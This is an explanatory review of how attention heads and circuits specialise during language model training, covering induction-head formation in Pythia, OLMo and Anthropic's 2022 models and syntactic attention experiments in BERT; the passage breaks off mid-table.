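# How component specialisation emerges and shifts during language model training

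## What specialised components are and how their training history is recorded

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Its internal parts start training with random weights and no particular function. By the end, many of them have functions that researchers can recognise. For example, one attention head copies names from earlier in a sentence, and another links a verb to its object. Component specialisation is the process by which the parts develop these functions. Researchers study it by saving copies of a model during training and running the same measurements on each copy.

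Most language models learn by next-token prediction. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. BERT, which Google released in 2018, instead learns by masked-word prediction, in which it estimates hidden words from the words on both sides. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.05 gives 3.0, and an even guess among 50,000 tokens gives 10.8. In each training step, the model processes a batch of text and an optimiser then shifts the weights slightly in a direction that should lower the average loss. The loss contains no term for what individual heads or neurons do, so any specialisation among them is a by-product of better prediction.

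### The parts of a transformer

The models in this literature are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the total after $L$ layers as follows, leaving out some rescaling steps:

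$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector for the token itself, $\text{Attn}_k$ is what the attention heads of layer $k$ add, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is what the feed-forward layer adds. Because these contributions are summed, a researcher can remove one and see what changes.

An attention head moves information between positions. From the residual stream at position $t$ it computes a query vector $q_t$, and from each position $s$ that it may read it computes a key vector $k_s$. The attention weight on position $s$ is

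$$A_{t,s} = \text{softmax}_s\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages a further set of vectors, the values, using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at $t$. So the queries and keys fix where a head reads, while the values and the output matrix fix what it copies. In a next-token model a head can read only the current and earlier positions. In BERT it can read in both directions.

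A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each number between the two matrices is a neuron. Many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things, so researchers also look for features, which are directions in a model's activations that represent one recognisable property of the text. After the last layer, a final matrix (the unembedding, or readout) gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

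Heads and feed-forward layers usually work in combination. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, define a circuit as the smallest part of the model's computational graph that is faithful to its behaviour on a task. A circuit is faithful if the model still behaves the same way when researchers corrupt everything outside the circuit. In practice, they looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, searching only sets with up to 5% of all connections.

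### Heads start out interchangeable

Swapping all the weights of two heads in the same layer leaves the model's predictions unchanged, because the layer sums the outputs of its heads. The architecture therefore reserves no job for any particular head. If two heads also began with identical weights, every training step would change them in the same way, barring other randomness in training, and they would stay identical. Random initial weights let them drift apart, which Barez and colleagues describe as a form of symmetry breaking.

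The symmetry holds only within a layer, because a head in a later layer can read what heads in earlier layers have written. Some functions depend on this order. For example, an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it, relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

Heads within the same layer also diverge from one another, at a speed that depends on the layer. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) scores how closely the weights of individual heads in Pythia-1.4B, a public model with 24 layers, match a pattern derived from the leading terms of the training gradient. The scores spread out faster among heads in layer 13 than among those in layers 2 and 24. The paper interprets this as a sign that specialisation begins in the middle of the network, though differences in weights alone do not show what any head does.

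Heads can differ without dividing any useful work. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, analysed a simplified attention layer whose behaviour they could calculate. With little training data and weak regularisation (a penalty on large weights), its heads became different because they fitted accidents of the sample rather than the distinct signals in the data. A researcher who saw only that the attention patterns differed could easily have mistaken this for specialisation, so calling a head specialised requires some test of what it does.

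### How researchers assign a role

The test that needs the least compute measures where a head attends. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, gave three models 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. In each sequence, a random pair of tokens, A then B, appeared among filler, and A appeared again at the end. Xu divided the attention that a head paid from the second A to B by a baseline for other positions, and counted the head as part of the induction circuit if the ratio was at least 50. The same screen covered five other patterns, including attention to the previous token and to the first token. To test for grammar, Catteau and colleagues used sentences in which linguists had marked each word's grammatical parent, and counted how often a head's strongest attention from a word went to that parent.

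Ablation tests what depends on a head by setting the head's output to zero, or to its average over many texts, and measuring how much worse the model does. Removing any group of heads may hurt performance, so Xu compares each group with randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

Patching is a more selective version of the same idea. Tigges and colleagues use the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the correct answer to "John". To patch a head, the researcher runs the model on both sentences and, in the first run, replaces that head's output with its output from the second. If the logit for "Mary" normally exceeds the logit for "John" by 3, but by only 1 after the replacement, the head carries information that helps the model tell the two sentences apart. Repeating this for every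 connection at every checkpoint would take too long, so Tigges and colleagues estimated most of the effects from gradients and used direct patching to check which types of head were involved.

Finally, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the model's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property in a form the probe can use. But a flexible probe may also succeed by learning the task itself, so researchers train the same probe on random labels as a check. They trust the original result more if accuracy on the random labels is much lower.

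These methods measure different things, so they can disagree. An attention pattern shows where a head reads but not what it writes. Two heads may read the same position and copy different information from it, or write something that no later component uses. A probe may pick up information left over from earlier processing that has no effect on the output. Ablation measures an effect, but removing an active head may change nothing if other heads can do the same work. Results can also depend on the test text. A head that looks like an induction head on random tokens may mostly do something else in ordinary prose.

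The disagreements occur in practice. Xu found heads that had lost their induction pattern during training but still mattered to the model's performance. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, examined a one-billion-parameter Pythia model after 1,000 training steps. Given the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", the model preferred "is" to "are". When they applied the readout matrix from the end of training to the same internal vector, the preference switched to "are". Over a larger set of such sentences, probes could detect whether the subject was plural before the model's own answers showed it. The model was still learning the readout, so a study based only on its answers would have dated the ability too late. The choice of measure can therefore shift the date at which a component appears to take up its role.

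### Checkpoints and the public models

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during training. Researchers can measure anything on a checkpoint that they can measure on a finished model, and they can resume training from it with one condition changed. But few developers published many checkpoints. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) surveyed the available model families and found 30 checkpoints for GPT-Neo, 8 for BLOOM and 2 for OPT, based on the model with the fewest in each family.

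Pythia is a suite of 16 language models, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for each model. Each size has two versions, one trained on the Pile, a public text collection, and the other on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. The smallest model has 48 attention heads and the largest has 1,440. Training runs for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, or about 300 billion tokens in total. The checkpoints are from initialisation, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. The early ones are close together because much of the change happens early. Within each version, models of all sizes were trained on the same text in the same order. Pythia includes tools to reconstruct that order, so researchers can look up what text a model had been trained on by any checkpoint.

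OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and the related OLMoE have much longer training runs. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only 8 of the 64 feed-forward blocks in a layer. Xu lists the first and last published checkpoints for one OLMo model and one OLMoE model, and *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) gives figures for the newer OLMo-2.

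| Model | First published checkpoint (tokens) | End of run (tokens) | Share of run before first checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0 | 300 billion | none |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion | 3,048 billion | 0.07% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 1 billion | about 4,000 billion (main stage) | 0.03% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 billion | 5,117 billion | 0.4% |

The missing shares are small, but they can contain the events of interest. OLMoE already had working induction heads at its first published checkpoint, so the public record doesn't show how they formed. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses an Olmo 3 checkpoint from step 0, so not every model in the OLMo family has this late start. Pythia still has the densest record of the start of training among the models in the table, while the OLMo models show what happens to a component over trillions of further tokens.

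Gaps between measured checkpoints cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Xu measured Pythia 1B at 1.1 billion tokens and next at 6.3 billion. By the second measurement, the model had induction heads and its first attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. It is unknown which appeared first, though Pythia's saved checkpoints between the two measurements could help settle this.

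### Comparing the heads at two checkpoints

After assigning roles to heads at two checkpoints, a researcher can check whether the same heads hold each role at both. The usual measure is Jaccard overlap, which is the number of heads that hold the role at both checkpoints divided by the number that hold it at either or both.

In a hypothetical model with 128 heads, heads A, B, C and D pass the test for induction early in training, and heads C, D, E and F pass it at the end. The two sets share two of their six distinct heads, so the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. If the model completes 90% of repeated sequences correctly at both checkpoints, the function has persisted even though half of the heads behind it have changed, and this change would not be noticeable from the model's answers.

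An overlap of 0.33 is far above chance, since two sets of four heads picked at random from 128 would have an average overlap of about 0.02. Knowing the early set therefore still helps a lot in predicting the late one. But the measure doesn't distinguish replacement from growth. If one head did the job early on and two more joined it later, the overlap would also be 1/3, even though no head had lost anything. Xu compared the first induction heads with the final ones and found overlaps of 0.33 in Pythia 1B, 0.33 in OLMo 1B and 0.29 in OLMoE. In OLMo 1B the heads had only accumulated, whereas in the other two models some strong early heads had dropped out.

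### What the final weights leave out

In the invented example, a training history would show that A and B once did the work and that E and F started doing it late, but the final weights would not. The final weights are also a poor guide to causes. Ablating a head in the finished model can show that a behaviour depends on it now, but as Barez and colleagues point out, this does not establish that the behaviour arose because the head formed. They cite Naomi Saphra's argument that anyone who studies only the final checkpoint risks mistaking the function or origin of what they find.

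Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, goes further and suggests that how a capability forms may be a more fundamental question than what it consists of in the finished model. Tigges and colleagues give some reason to doubt that the training history is always needed. In the Pythia models they followed, individual heads changed, but the procedure for solving the John-and-Mary task stayed much the same once it had formed. They concluded that an analysis of the finished model can hold for earlier and later stages too. Their evidence comes from one simple task in one family of models. If the finding holds more widely, the finished model may be enough to identify the procedure, and the history matters most for explaining which components carry it out and how they came to do so.

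## Observing training runs: induction heads form in a short window

Induction heads are a well-documented example of components specialising during training. They form early and quickly in models of very different sizes. As they form, the models also become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Researchers disagree about how much of this improvement the heads cause.

### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

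Suppose a model has read the tokens A B C A B. If the text is repeating, C comes next. A transformer can predict C using two attention heads in different layers.

A previous-token head attends from each position to the token just before it and copies that token's identity into the current position. The vector at the first B then also carries the information "preceded by A", and the vector at C carries "preceded by B". The induction head is in a later layer. At the final B, its query matches keys that carry "preceded by B", so it attends to C. Its value and output matrices then copy C, which raises the logit for C as the next token.

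The identity of C affects only the copying, not the match, so the rule can work for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in the training text. Some models may use a different mechanism. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, saw evidence that in GPT-2 an earlier head finds where the current token appeared before, and the induction head then attends to the position right after that earlier occurrence.

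In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a test of the two-step account in two-layer models without feed-forward layers. The Redwood team replaced a head's attention pattern with an idealised one and measured how much of the damage from ablating the head this avoided. The idealised pattern avoided 99% of the damage for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a pattern that attended only to exact matches and to the first token avoided about 65%. Adding matches on the last two tokens (A B instead of just B) avoided another 10 percentage points. The simple rule therefore describes most, but not all, of what the induction head does.

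To find induction heads in a large model, researchers use a score. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, calculate it on a sequence of $n$ random tokens followed by an exact repeat, usually with $n = 50$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\;i-n+1}$$

Here $A$ is the head's attention weight. The token at position $i$ last appeared at $i-n$, so the token that followed it is at $i-n+1$. In A B C A B C, for example, the second B is at position 5 and should attend to the C at position 3. A score of 1 means the head always puts all its attention on the right token. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores of 0.87 to 0.98 in eight small open models. A random head would score about 0.01. Random tokens make the test stricter, because a head can't do well by attending to words that would plausibly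 come next.

Olsson and colleagues counted a head as an induction head only if it had a high score and also raised the logit of the token it attended to. This excluded a few heads in their larger models that attended to the right token but whose output favoured other tokens.

### Four changes in the same window

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 models through training, with one run per model. Most were small, with one to six layers, and some of these had no feed-forward layers. Six larger models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The team saved 200 checkpoints of each small model over about 10 billion tokens, but only 14 or 15 of each larger one, doubling the interval each time.

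"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. A model that uses context well predicts the 500th token better, so the difference is negative. Early in training, the loss was less than 0.15 nats lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. Later in training it was about 0.4 nats lower, which means the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

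Most of this improvement came between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, or 1–2% of the way through for the large models. Induction heads formed in the same window. The training loss also showed a small bump where it fell unusually steeply, the only place where the curve was not convex. The fourth change was in the models' predictions as a whole. The team recorded each checkpoint's loss on the same 10,000 tokens and used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which these losses varied. On the resulting plot, each model's path through training turned sharply during the window. Olsson and colleagues called the whole event a phase change. It came somewhat earlier in the small models, at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens.

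The models' successes and mistakes changed as expected from the mechanism. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, one model became much better at completing "The Dursleys" after the name had appeared. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Changes to the training settings probably do not explain the transition, though this is less certain for the small models. Their weight decay changed only at about 5 billion tokens, after the transition, but their learning rate was still rising over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of the window.

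After the window, the in-context learning score hardly changed. It was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predicted better, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, which the score doesn't measure. A model could still be learning while its score stays flat, because the loss at token 50 keeps falling, and reducing a lower loss by the same amount is probably harder.

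### Why one layer is not enough

The one-layer models showed none of these changes. In the first layer, the key at each position depends on the token at that position, not the one before it. In the sequence A B C A B, a head can find the earlier B, but it can't pick out C as the token that came after B, because that requires a head in an earlier layer to have written "preceded by B" into C's vector. Aoyama and colleagues note that a single layer can in theory succeed if its vectors are exponentially larger.

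This gave Olsson and colleagues a way to intervene. They altered the attention formula so that each key could include part of the previous token's key:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha)\right)k_{j-1}$$

Each head has its own trainable number $\alpha$, which the function $\sigma$ converts into a value between 0 and 1. If training pushes $\sigma(\alpha)$ to 0, the key at C is the key of the B before it, and the final B can match it without using an earlier layer. The team called this a "smeared key".

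One-layer models with smeared keys went through the transition, while ordinary one-layer models with the same training did not. Two-layer models with smeared keys went through it earlier than ordinary ones. If in-context learning had other major sources besides induction, some of the improvement should have stayed at its usual time.

The smeared-key experiment is better evidence than a coincidence in timing, because the researchers changed when induction heads could form and the gain in in-context learning shifted with them. But smeared keys make the preceding token available to every head, so they could also help other mechanisms that need it. The smeared-key models described also had only one or two layers. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and that larger models may have other mechanisms.

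*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) goes further by building a dedicated copying head into 1.7-billion-parameter models and comparing them with ordinary models of the same size. In a test with 128-token sequences, the models with the built-in head copied better, but the rest of their network contained only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. Fewer heads seem to specialise in a role when another part of the model already performs it.

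### Causal evidence in small models, correlations in large ones

The most direct evidence in the 2022 study comes from ablation. Olsson and colleagues ran each small model twice on the same text. In the first run they recorded where every head attended, and in the second they set one head's output to zero but forced the other heads to attend where they had before. This method measures the information a head passes on, but it misses most of what a previous-token head contributes, because that head mainly affects where the induction head attends.

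In small models without feed-forward layers, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads from the start of the transition to the end of training. Ablation is easy to interpret in these models because the heads' contributions roughly add up, and only heads can bring in information from earlier tokens. In models with feed-forward layers, removing a head can also disrupt neurons that depend on it. In one six-layer model of this kind, removing one of the induction heads had the opposite effect on the in-context learning score. The team ran no ablations on the six larger models because the computation required grows faster than model size.

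They graded their own evidence accordingly:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For large models, part of the evidence comes from individual heads that do more than copy. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that passed the random-token test also attended to the matching word when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another head matched categories, such as a month followed by an animal, and put about 65% of its attention on correct earlier examples. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the same mechanism can match similar items as well as identical ones.

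*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate type of induction head that copies whole words or concepts and is responsible for word-by-word translation. Ablating the heads that copy single tokens made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. More abstract behaviour, such as translation, may therefore depend largely on different heads from literal copying.

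*Reading Without a Reader* extends the ablation evidence to public models, again small ones. Removing the strongest induction head hurt the completion of copied sequences significantly more than removing random heads in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. The effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Removing the feed-forward layer at the same depth often did at least as much damage, so the head is only part of what the task depends on. The test used artificial copying, the task induction heads are best at.

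### Two meanings of in-context learning

The term "in-context learning" has two common meanings. Olsson and colleagues used it for the fall in loss as a text gets longer. Many other researchers use it for few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains a few examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and the model has to complete a new one. Few-shot learning is usually measured by the share of correct answers. Olsson and colleagues chose to measure loss because it covers all kinds of text and requires no choice of tasks, but they acknowledged that it doesn't isolate any particular ability.

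A model can improve on one measure without improving equally on the other. When a name recurs throughout a novel, copying is enough to help the model predict later tokens. To translate a new word, the model has to infer the task from the examples, and the answer may not appear in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested both measures in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks by giving each model ten examples and a new question. They then removed induction heads, except those that ranked in the top 2% as function vector heads, which carry a summary of the task shown in the prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced few-shot accuracy by about as much as removing random heads did.

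Removing induction heads, however, raised loss more than removing function vector heads did in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, neither removal had much more effect on loss than removing random heads. The study is therefore consistent with the claim that induction heads lower the loss on later tokens, but it is strong evidence against treating them as the main source of few-shot ability in larger models. It also shows why earlier ablations had seemed to support that view. When heads with both properties were not excluded, removing induction heads did reduce few-shot accuracy, but most of the reduction came from those heads.

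### What sets the timing

Aoyama and colleagues found that the point in training at which induction heads form depends on the training settings, although the token counts in the 2022 study suggest that it is roughly fixed. They trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text, varying the number of sequences per batch and the sequence length. At each of 30 checkpoints, they recorded the highest induction score of any head. They fitted three straight segments to the curve of these scores and took the end of the initial flat segment as the onset.

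After adding six public Pythia models, they had 35 onsets to which they could fit an equation. If $B$ is the number of sequences per batch and $C$ is the number of tokens in each, the number of training steps before onset is

$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000$$

Each step processes $B \times C$ tokens, so the number of tokens before onset is

$$N = U B C = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

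Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps before onset by about 23% but raises the number of tokens by about 55%. For Pythia, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per batch, the equation puts the onset at about step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens. The onset is the point where the score starts to rise, and the heads finish forming later.

Model size made no significant difference to onset, though the evidence is weaker for large models, because every model above 350 million parameters was a Pythia model with the same batch size and sequence length. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates the equation's accuracy, since both counts include the factor $B \times C$, which varies enormously between runs. In a more informative cross-validation test, the researchers fitted the equation to 28 models and predicted the other 7. It explained between 77%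 and 93% of the variation in onset, depending on which models they held out. Repeating six of the settings with three random seeds gave similar onsets each time.

The equation also seems to leave out some factors that affect onset. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models on about a million tokens per step, in sequences of 8,192 tokens. For these settings the equation gives an onset of about 0.4 billion tokens, well before the observed window of 1 to 3 billion. Their sequences were longer than any in the fitted data, and their slowly rising learning rate may have delayed the heads' formation. Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that very long sequences delay onset, perhaps because there are more wrong positions the head can attend to.

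By contrast, *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) reports that three models with different batch sizes all learned to copy from context after around 38,000 steps, regardless of how many tokens they had processed. The learning rate affected the timing. That study measured successful copying, while the equation concerns attention. Aoyama and colleagues found that accuracy rises later than the attention score, which could account for part of the difference.

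Repetition in the text affects how strong the heads become. Aoyama and colleagues selected natural 64-token passages and varied the share that contained a repeated pair of tokens. When the share was larger, the induction score rose faster and ended higher, but the time of onset did not change significantly. When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

To study repetition more precisely, they generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of web pages and controlled two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the sequence. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, the second A and the second E, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

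Across 60 models, reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with the two values swapped, although both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs. The fitted boundary, at which the best head reaches a score of about one half, was

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

This boundary does not carry over directly to natural text. In 64-token passages of the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, the average frequency is about 0.17 and the average reliability about 0.07. At that frequency the boundary requires a reliability of about 0.30, yet models trained on such passages still formed induction heads. One likely reason is that some passages of real text contain a great deal of repetition and others little, whereas the artificial text had the same rates throughout.

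A last experiment used fully artificial languages. Induction heads formed only if the language had word categories and a few very common words alongside many rare ones, as natural languages do, unless repetition was plentiful, in which case neither property was needed. Natural text directly supports the timing equation and the effect of repeated pairs on head strength, while the evidence for the exact boundary and the role of word categories comes from generated data.

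### Coinciding changes as evidence of cause

The four simultaneous changes are unlikely to be a coincidence, since they recurred in every model with more than one layer. More than 75% of the final in-context learning, as measured by loss, appeared during the window. But the models were not fully independent tests. Apart from a set trained only on books, Olsson and colleagues trained their models on largely the same kinds of data, and models that shared a dataset saw the same text in the same order.

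The larger models also have few measurements at the critical time. One checkpoint fell at about 2.15 billion tokens and the next, for most of these models, at about 4.3 billion, so the order of any changes in between is unknown. With closely spaced checkpoints, timing can rule out some explanations, because a head that forms after an ability first appears cannot have caused that ability to appear.

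Even if the two changes coincided exactly, they could have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the transition might be the point at which a model learns the general ability to combine heads across layers. Induction heads would then be one of several results, and a larger model, with more heads to combine, would have more capacity for the others. A sudden change in the total also does not show that any single head changed suddenly. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many heads developed gradually and their combined effect produced the sharp transition.

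Interventions can separate these possibilities, but so far they have done so mainly in small models. In a toy model whose training reduces to 19 numbers, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) traces the drop in loss to the three numbers that make up an induction head. No comparable result exists for the 13-billion-parameter model of 2022.

Induction heads may drive in-context learning when they form but matter less later in training. Olsson and colleagues thought their evidence for this causal role was stronger during the transition than at the end of training, since the mechanism could change while the in-context learning score stayed the same. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, around step 1,000 of 143,000. By the end of training, removing induction heads from the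 larger models hardly affected few-shot accuracy, as long as the function vector heads stayed in place.

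## Intervening in training: syntactic attention in BERT

Olsson and colleagues used smeared keys, a change to the model's architecture, to let one kind of head form sooner. Researchers can also change the loss to hold a specialisation back, then see what the model fails to learn without it. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* with heads that follow grammar in BERT-Base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, which has 12 layers of 12 heads.

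Syntactic attention structure (SAS) is the tendency of particular attention heads to attend from a word to words grammatically related to it. Earlier researchers had found SAS in trained models and had reported that removing these specialised heads did more damage than removing others. Neither finding settled whether a model needs SAS to learn grammar.

### Measuring grammar in attention

In a dependency analysis of a sentence, every word except the main one has a single parent, the word it modifies or completes. In "The bird builds ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests" (an adjectival modifier relation), and the parent of "nests" is "builds" (a direct object relation). If BERT has to fill in a hidden "nests", both "builds" and "ugly" help, because the missing word must name something that a bird can build and that can be ugly. One attention head might link adjectives to their nouns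 while another links objects to their verbs.

To score a head, Chen and colleagues let it guess each word's parent. The guess for word $x_i$ by head $h$ in layer $l$ is the word with the strongest attention to or from $x_i$:

$$f_{h,l}(x_i) = \arg\max_{x_j}\ \max\left(\alpha_{ij}^{(h,l)},\ \alpha_{ji}^{(h,l)}\right)$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ and $\alpha_{ji}$ are the attention weights between words $i$ and $j$ in each direction. For each grammatical relation, the researchers then choose the head that predicts the most parents correctly. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the share of all words whose parent the chosen head predicts correctly. Suppose the best head for adjectives finds the parents of 70 out of 100 adjectives, and the best head for objects finds the parents of 150 out of 300 objects. The UAS for the two relations together is 220/400, or 0.55.

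The score is more lenient than a test of a real parser. It uses the correct relation to decide which head's prediction to count, and the formulas use the same 1,000 *Wall Street Journal* documents to choose the heads and to score them. It also ignores the other heads, so it can rise sharply when only a few heads specialise.

UAS describes the inside of the model, so the researchers used BLiMP to test grammatical ability through the model's outputs. This benchmark has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In each pair only one sentence is grammatical, as with "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". BERT does not assign a probability to a whole sentence, so the researchers hid each token in turn and added up the log probabilities the model gave those tokens. The model is right if the grammatical sentence gets the higher total, and guessing would give an accuracy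 of 0.5. The researchers also tested the model on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, after training it a little further on examples of each task.

### Locating a break in a curve

To say which of several changes came first, the researchers needed a date for each. They defined the break in a curve $f$ as the point where its slope increases most:

$$\text{break}(f,\Delta) = \arg\max_t\ \big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

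The first bracket is the change over the next $\Delta$ steps and the second is the change over the previous $\Delta$ steps. In an invented run with $\Delta$ set to 5,000, UAS is 0.20 at step 15,000, 0.22 at 20,000, 0.45 at 25,000 and 0.47 at 30,000. The first bracket minus the second is 0.23 − 0.02 = 0.21 at step 20,000 and 0.02 − 0.23 = −0.21 at step 25,000, so the break is at 20,000, where the rise begins. The formula finds the start of a steep fall in a quantity such as the loss only if $f$ is that quantity with its sign reversed.

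The formula picks the point with the largest value, and even a curve that bends very gently has one, so the formula can identify when a break happened but can't show that there was one. The researchers relied on the curves themselves as evidence of a break. The jumps remained when they replaced accuracy with continuous scores, and when they measured progress by how far the weights had moved instead of by the number of steps.

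### Structure first, then ability

Chen and colleagues trained BERT-Base from three random starting points on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. They analysed only the first 300,000 of a planned million steps because the runs later became numerically unstable.

In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. UAS jumped at the start of this fall and then levelled off. The team called this jump the structure onset. BLiMP accuracy rose sharply during the second part of the fall, and they called this rise the capabilities onset. Most GLUE tasks improved at the structure onset, but accuracy on some of BLiMP's 67 sets dropped then, before the general improvement.

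BERT's internal vectors also became more complex between the two onsets. Chen and colleagues estimated how many independent dimensions the vectors representing whole inputs occupied. This number fell for most of training but rose between the onsets, and a complexity estimate based on the size of the gradient rose at the same time. They describe the interval as a memorisation phase, in which the model takes in information quickly before compressing it. They acknowledge that different measures of complexity can rank the same models very differently, so this interpretation is less secure than the order of the two onsets.

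Other BERT runs are consistent with that order but do not confirm it. MultiBERTs is a public set of 25 BERT models trained from different random starting points, and five of them have intermediate checkpoints. In those five, UAS and BLiMP accuracy had both already risen by step 20,000, and the checkpoints are too far apart to show which rose first. The jump in SAS can also be seen without following a single run through time. Catteau and colleagues found that syntactic heads emerge sharply in a smaller BERT as the training set grows.

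Naomi Saphra, one of the researchers on the 2023 study, said in an interview for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that if a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should arise together. The BERT runs are consistent with this, but as with induction heads, an intervention is needed to rule out a common cause of both the structure and the ability.

### Rewarding or penalising syntactic attention

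The intervention was an extra term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_{(p,\,c)} \gamma(p, c)$$

$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the usual loss for masked-word prediction, and the sum runs over every pair of a parent $p$ and its child $c$ in the text. An automatic parser identified the pairs in advance. For each pair, $\gamma$ measures the strongest attention between the two words anywhere in the model:

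$$\gamma(p, c) = \max_{\text{all heads}} \alpha_{p \to c} + \max_{\text{all heads}} \alpha_{c \to p}$$

Here $\alpha_{p \to c}$ is a head's attention from the parent to the child, and $\alpha_{c \to p}$ is its attention from the child to the parent.

Because training minimises the total loss, a positive $\lambda$ suppresses SAS by making attention between grammatical relatives raise the loss, and a negative $\lambda$ promotes SAS by making the same attention lower it. At $\lambda = 0$ the model trains normally. For a pair whose strongest weights are 0.6 in one direction and 0.3 in the other, $\gamma$ is 0.9, so with $\lambda = 0.001$ the pair adds 0.0009 to the loss. This is a tiny amount, but a sequence of 512 tokens contains hundreds of pairs.

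Taking the maximum over all heads and layers means the penalty always applies to whichever head attends most strongly to a syntactic relative, so the model can't avoid it by shifting this attention to a different head. The reward requires only one head to attend to a relative, so the others can specialise in something else.

The team compared four versions of the model after 100,000 steps. The first was a baseline. They promoted SAS throughout training in the second and suppressed it throughout in the third. In the fourth, they suppressed SAS for the first 3,000 steps and then set $\lambda$ to 0. The table gives averages over three runs with standard errors.

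| Model | MLM loss (lower is better) | GLUE average | BLiMP average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.77 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.02 |
| SAS promoted throughout | 2.39 ± 0.03 | 0.59 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.01 |
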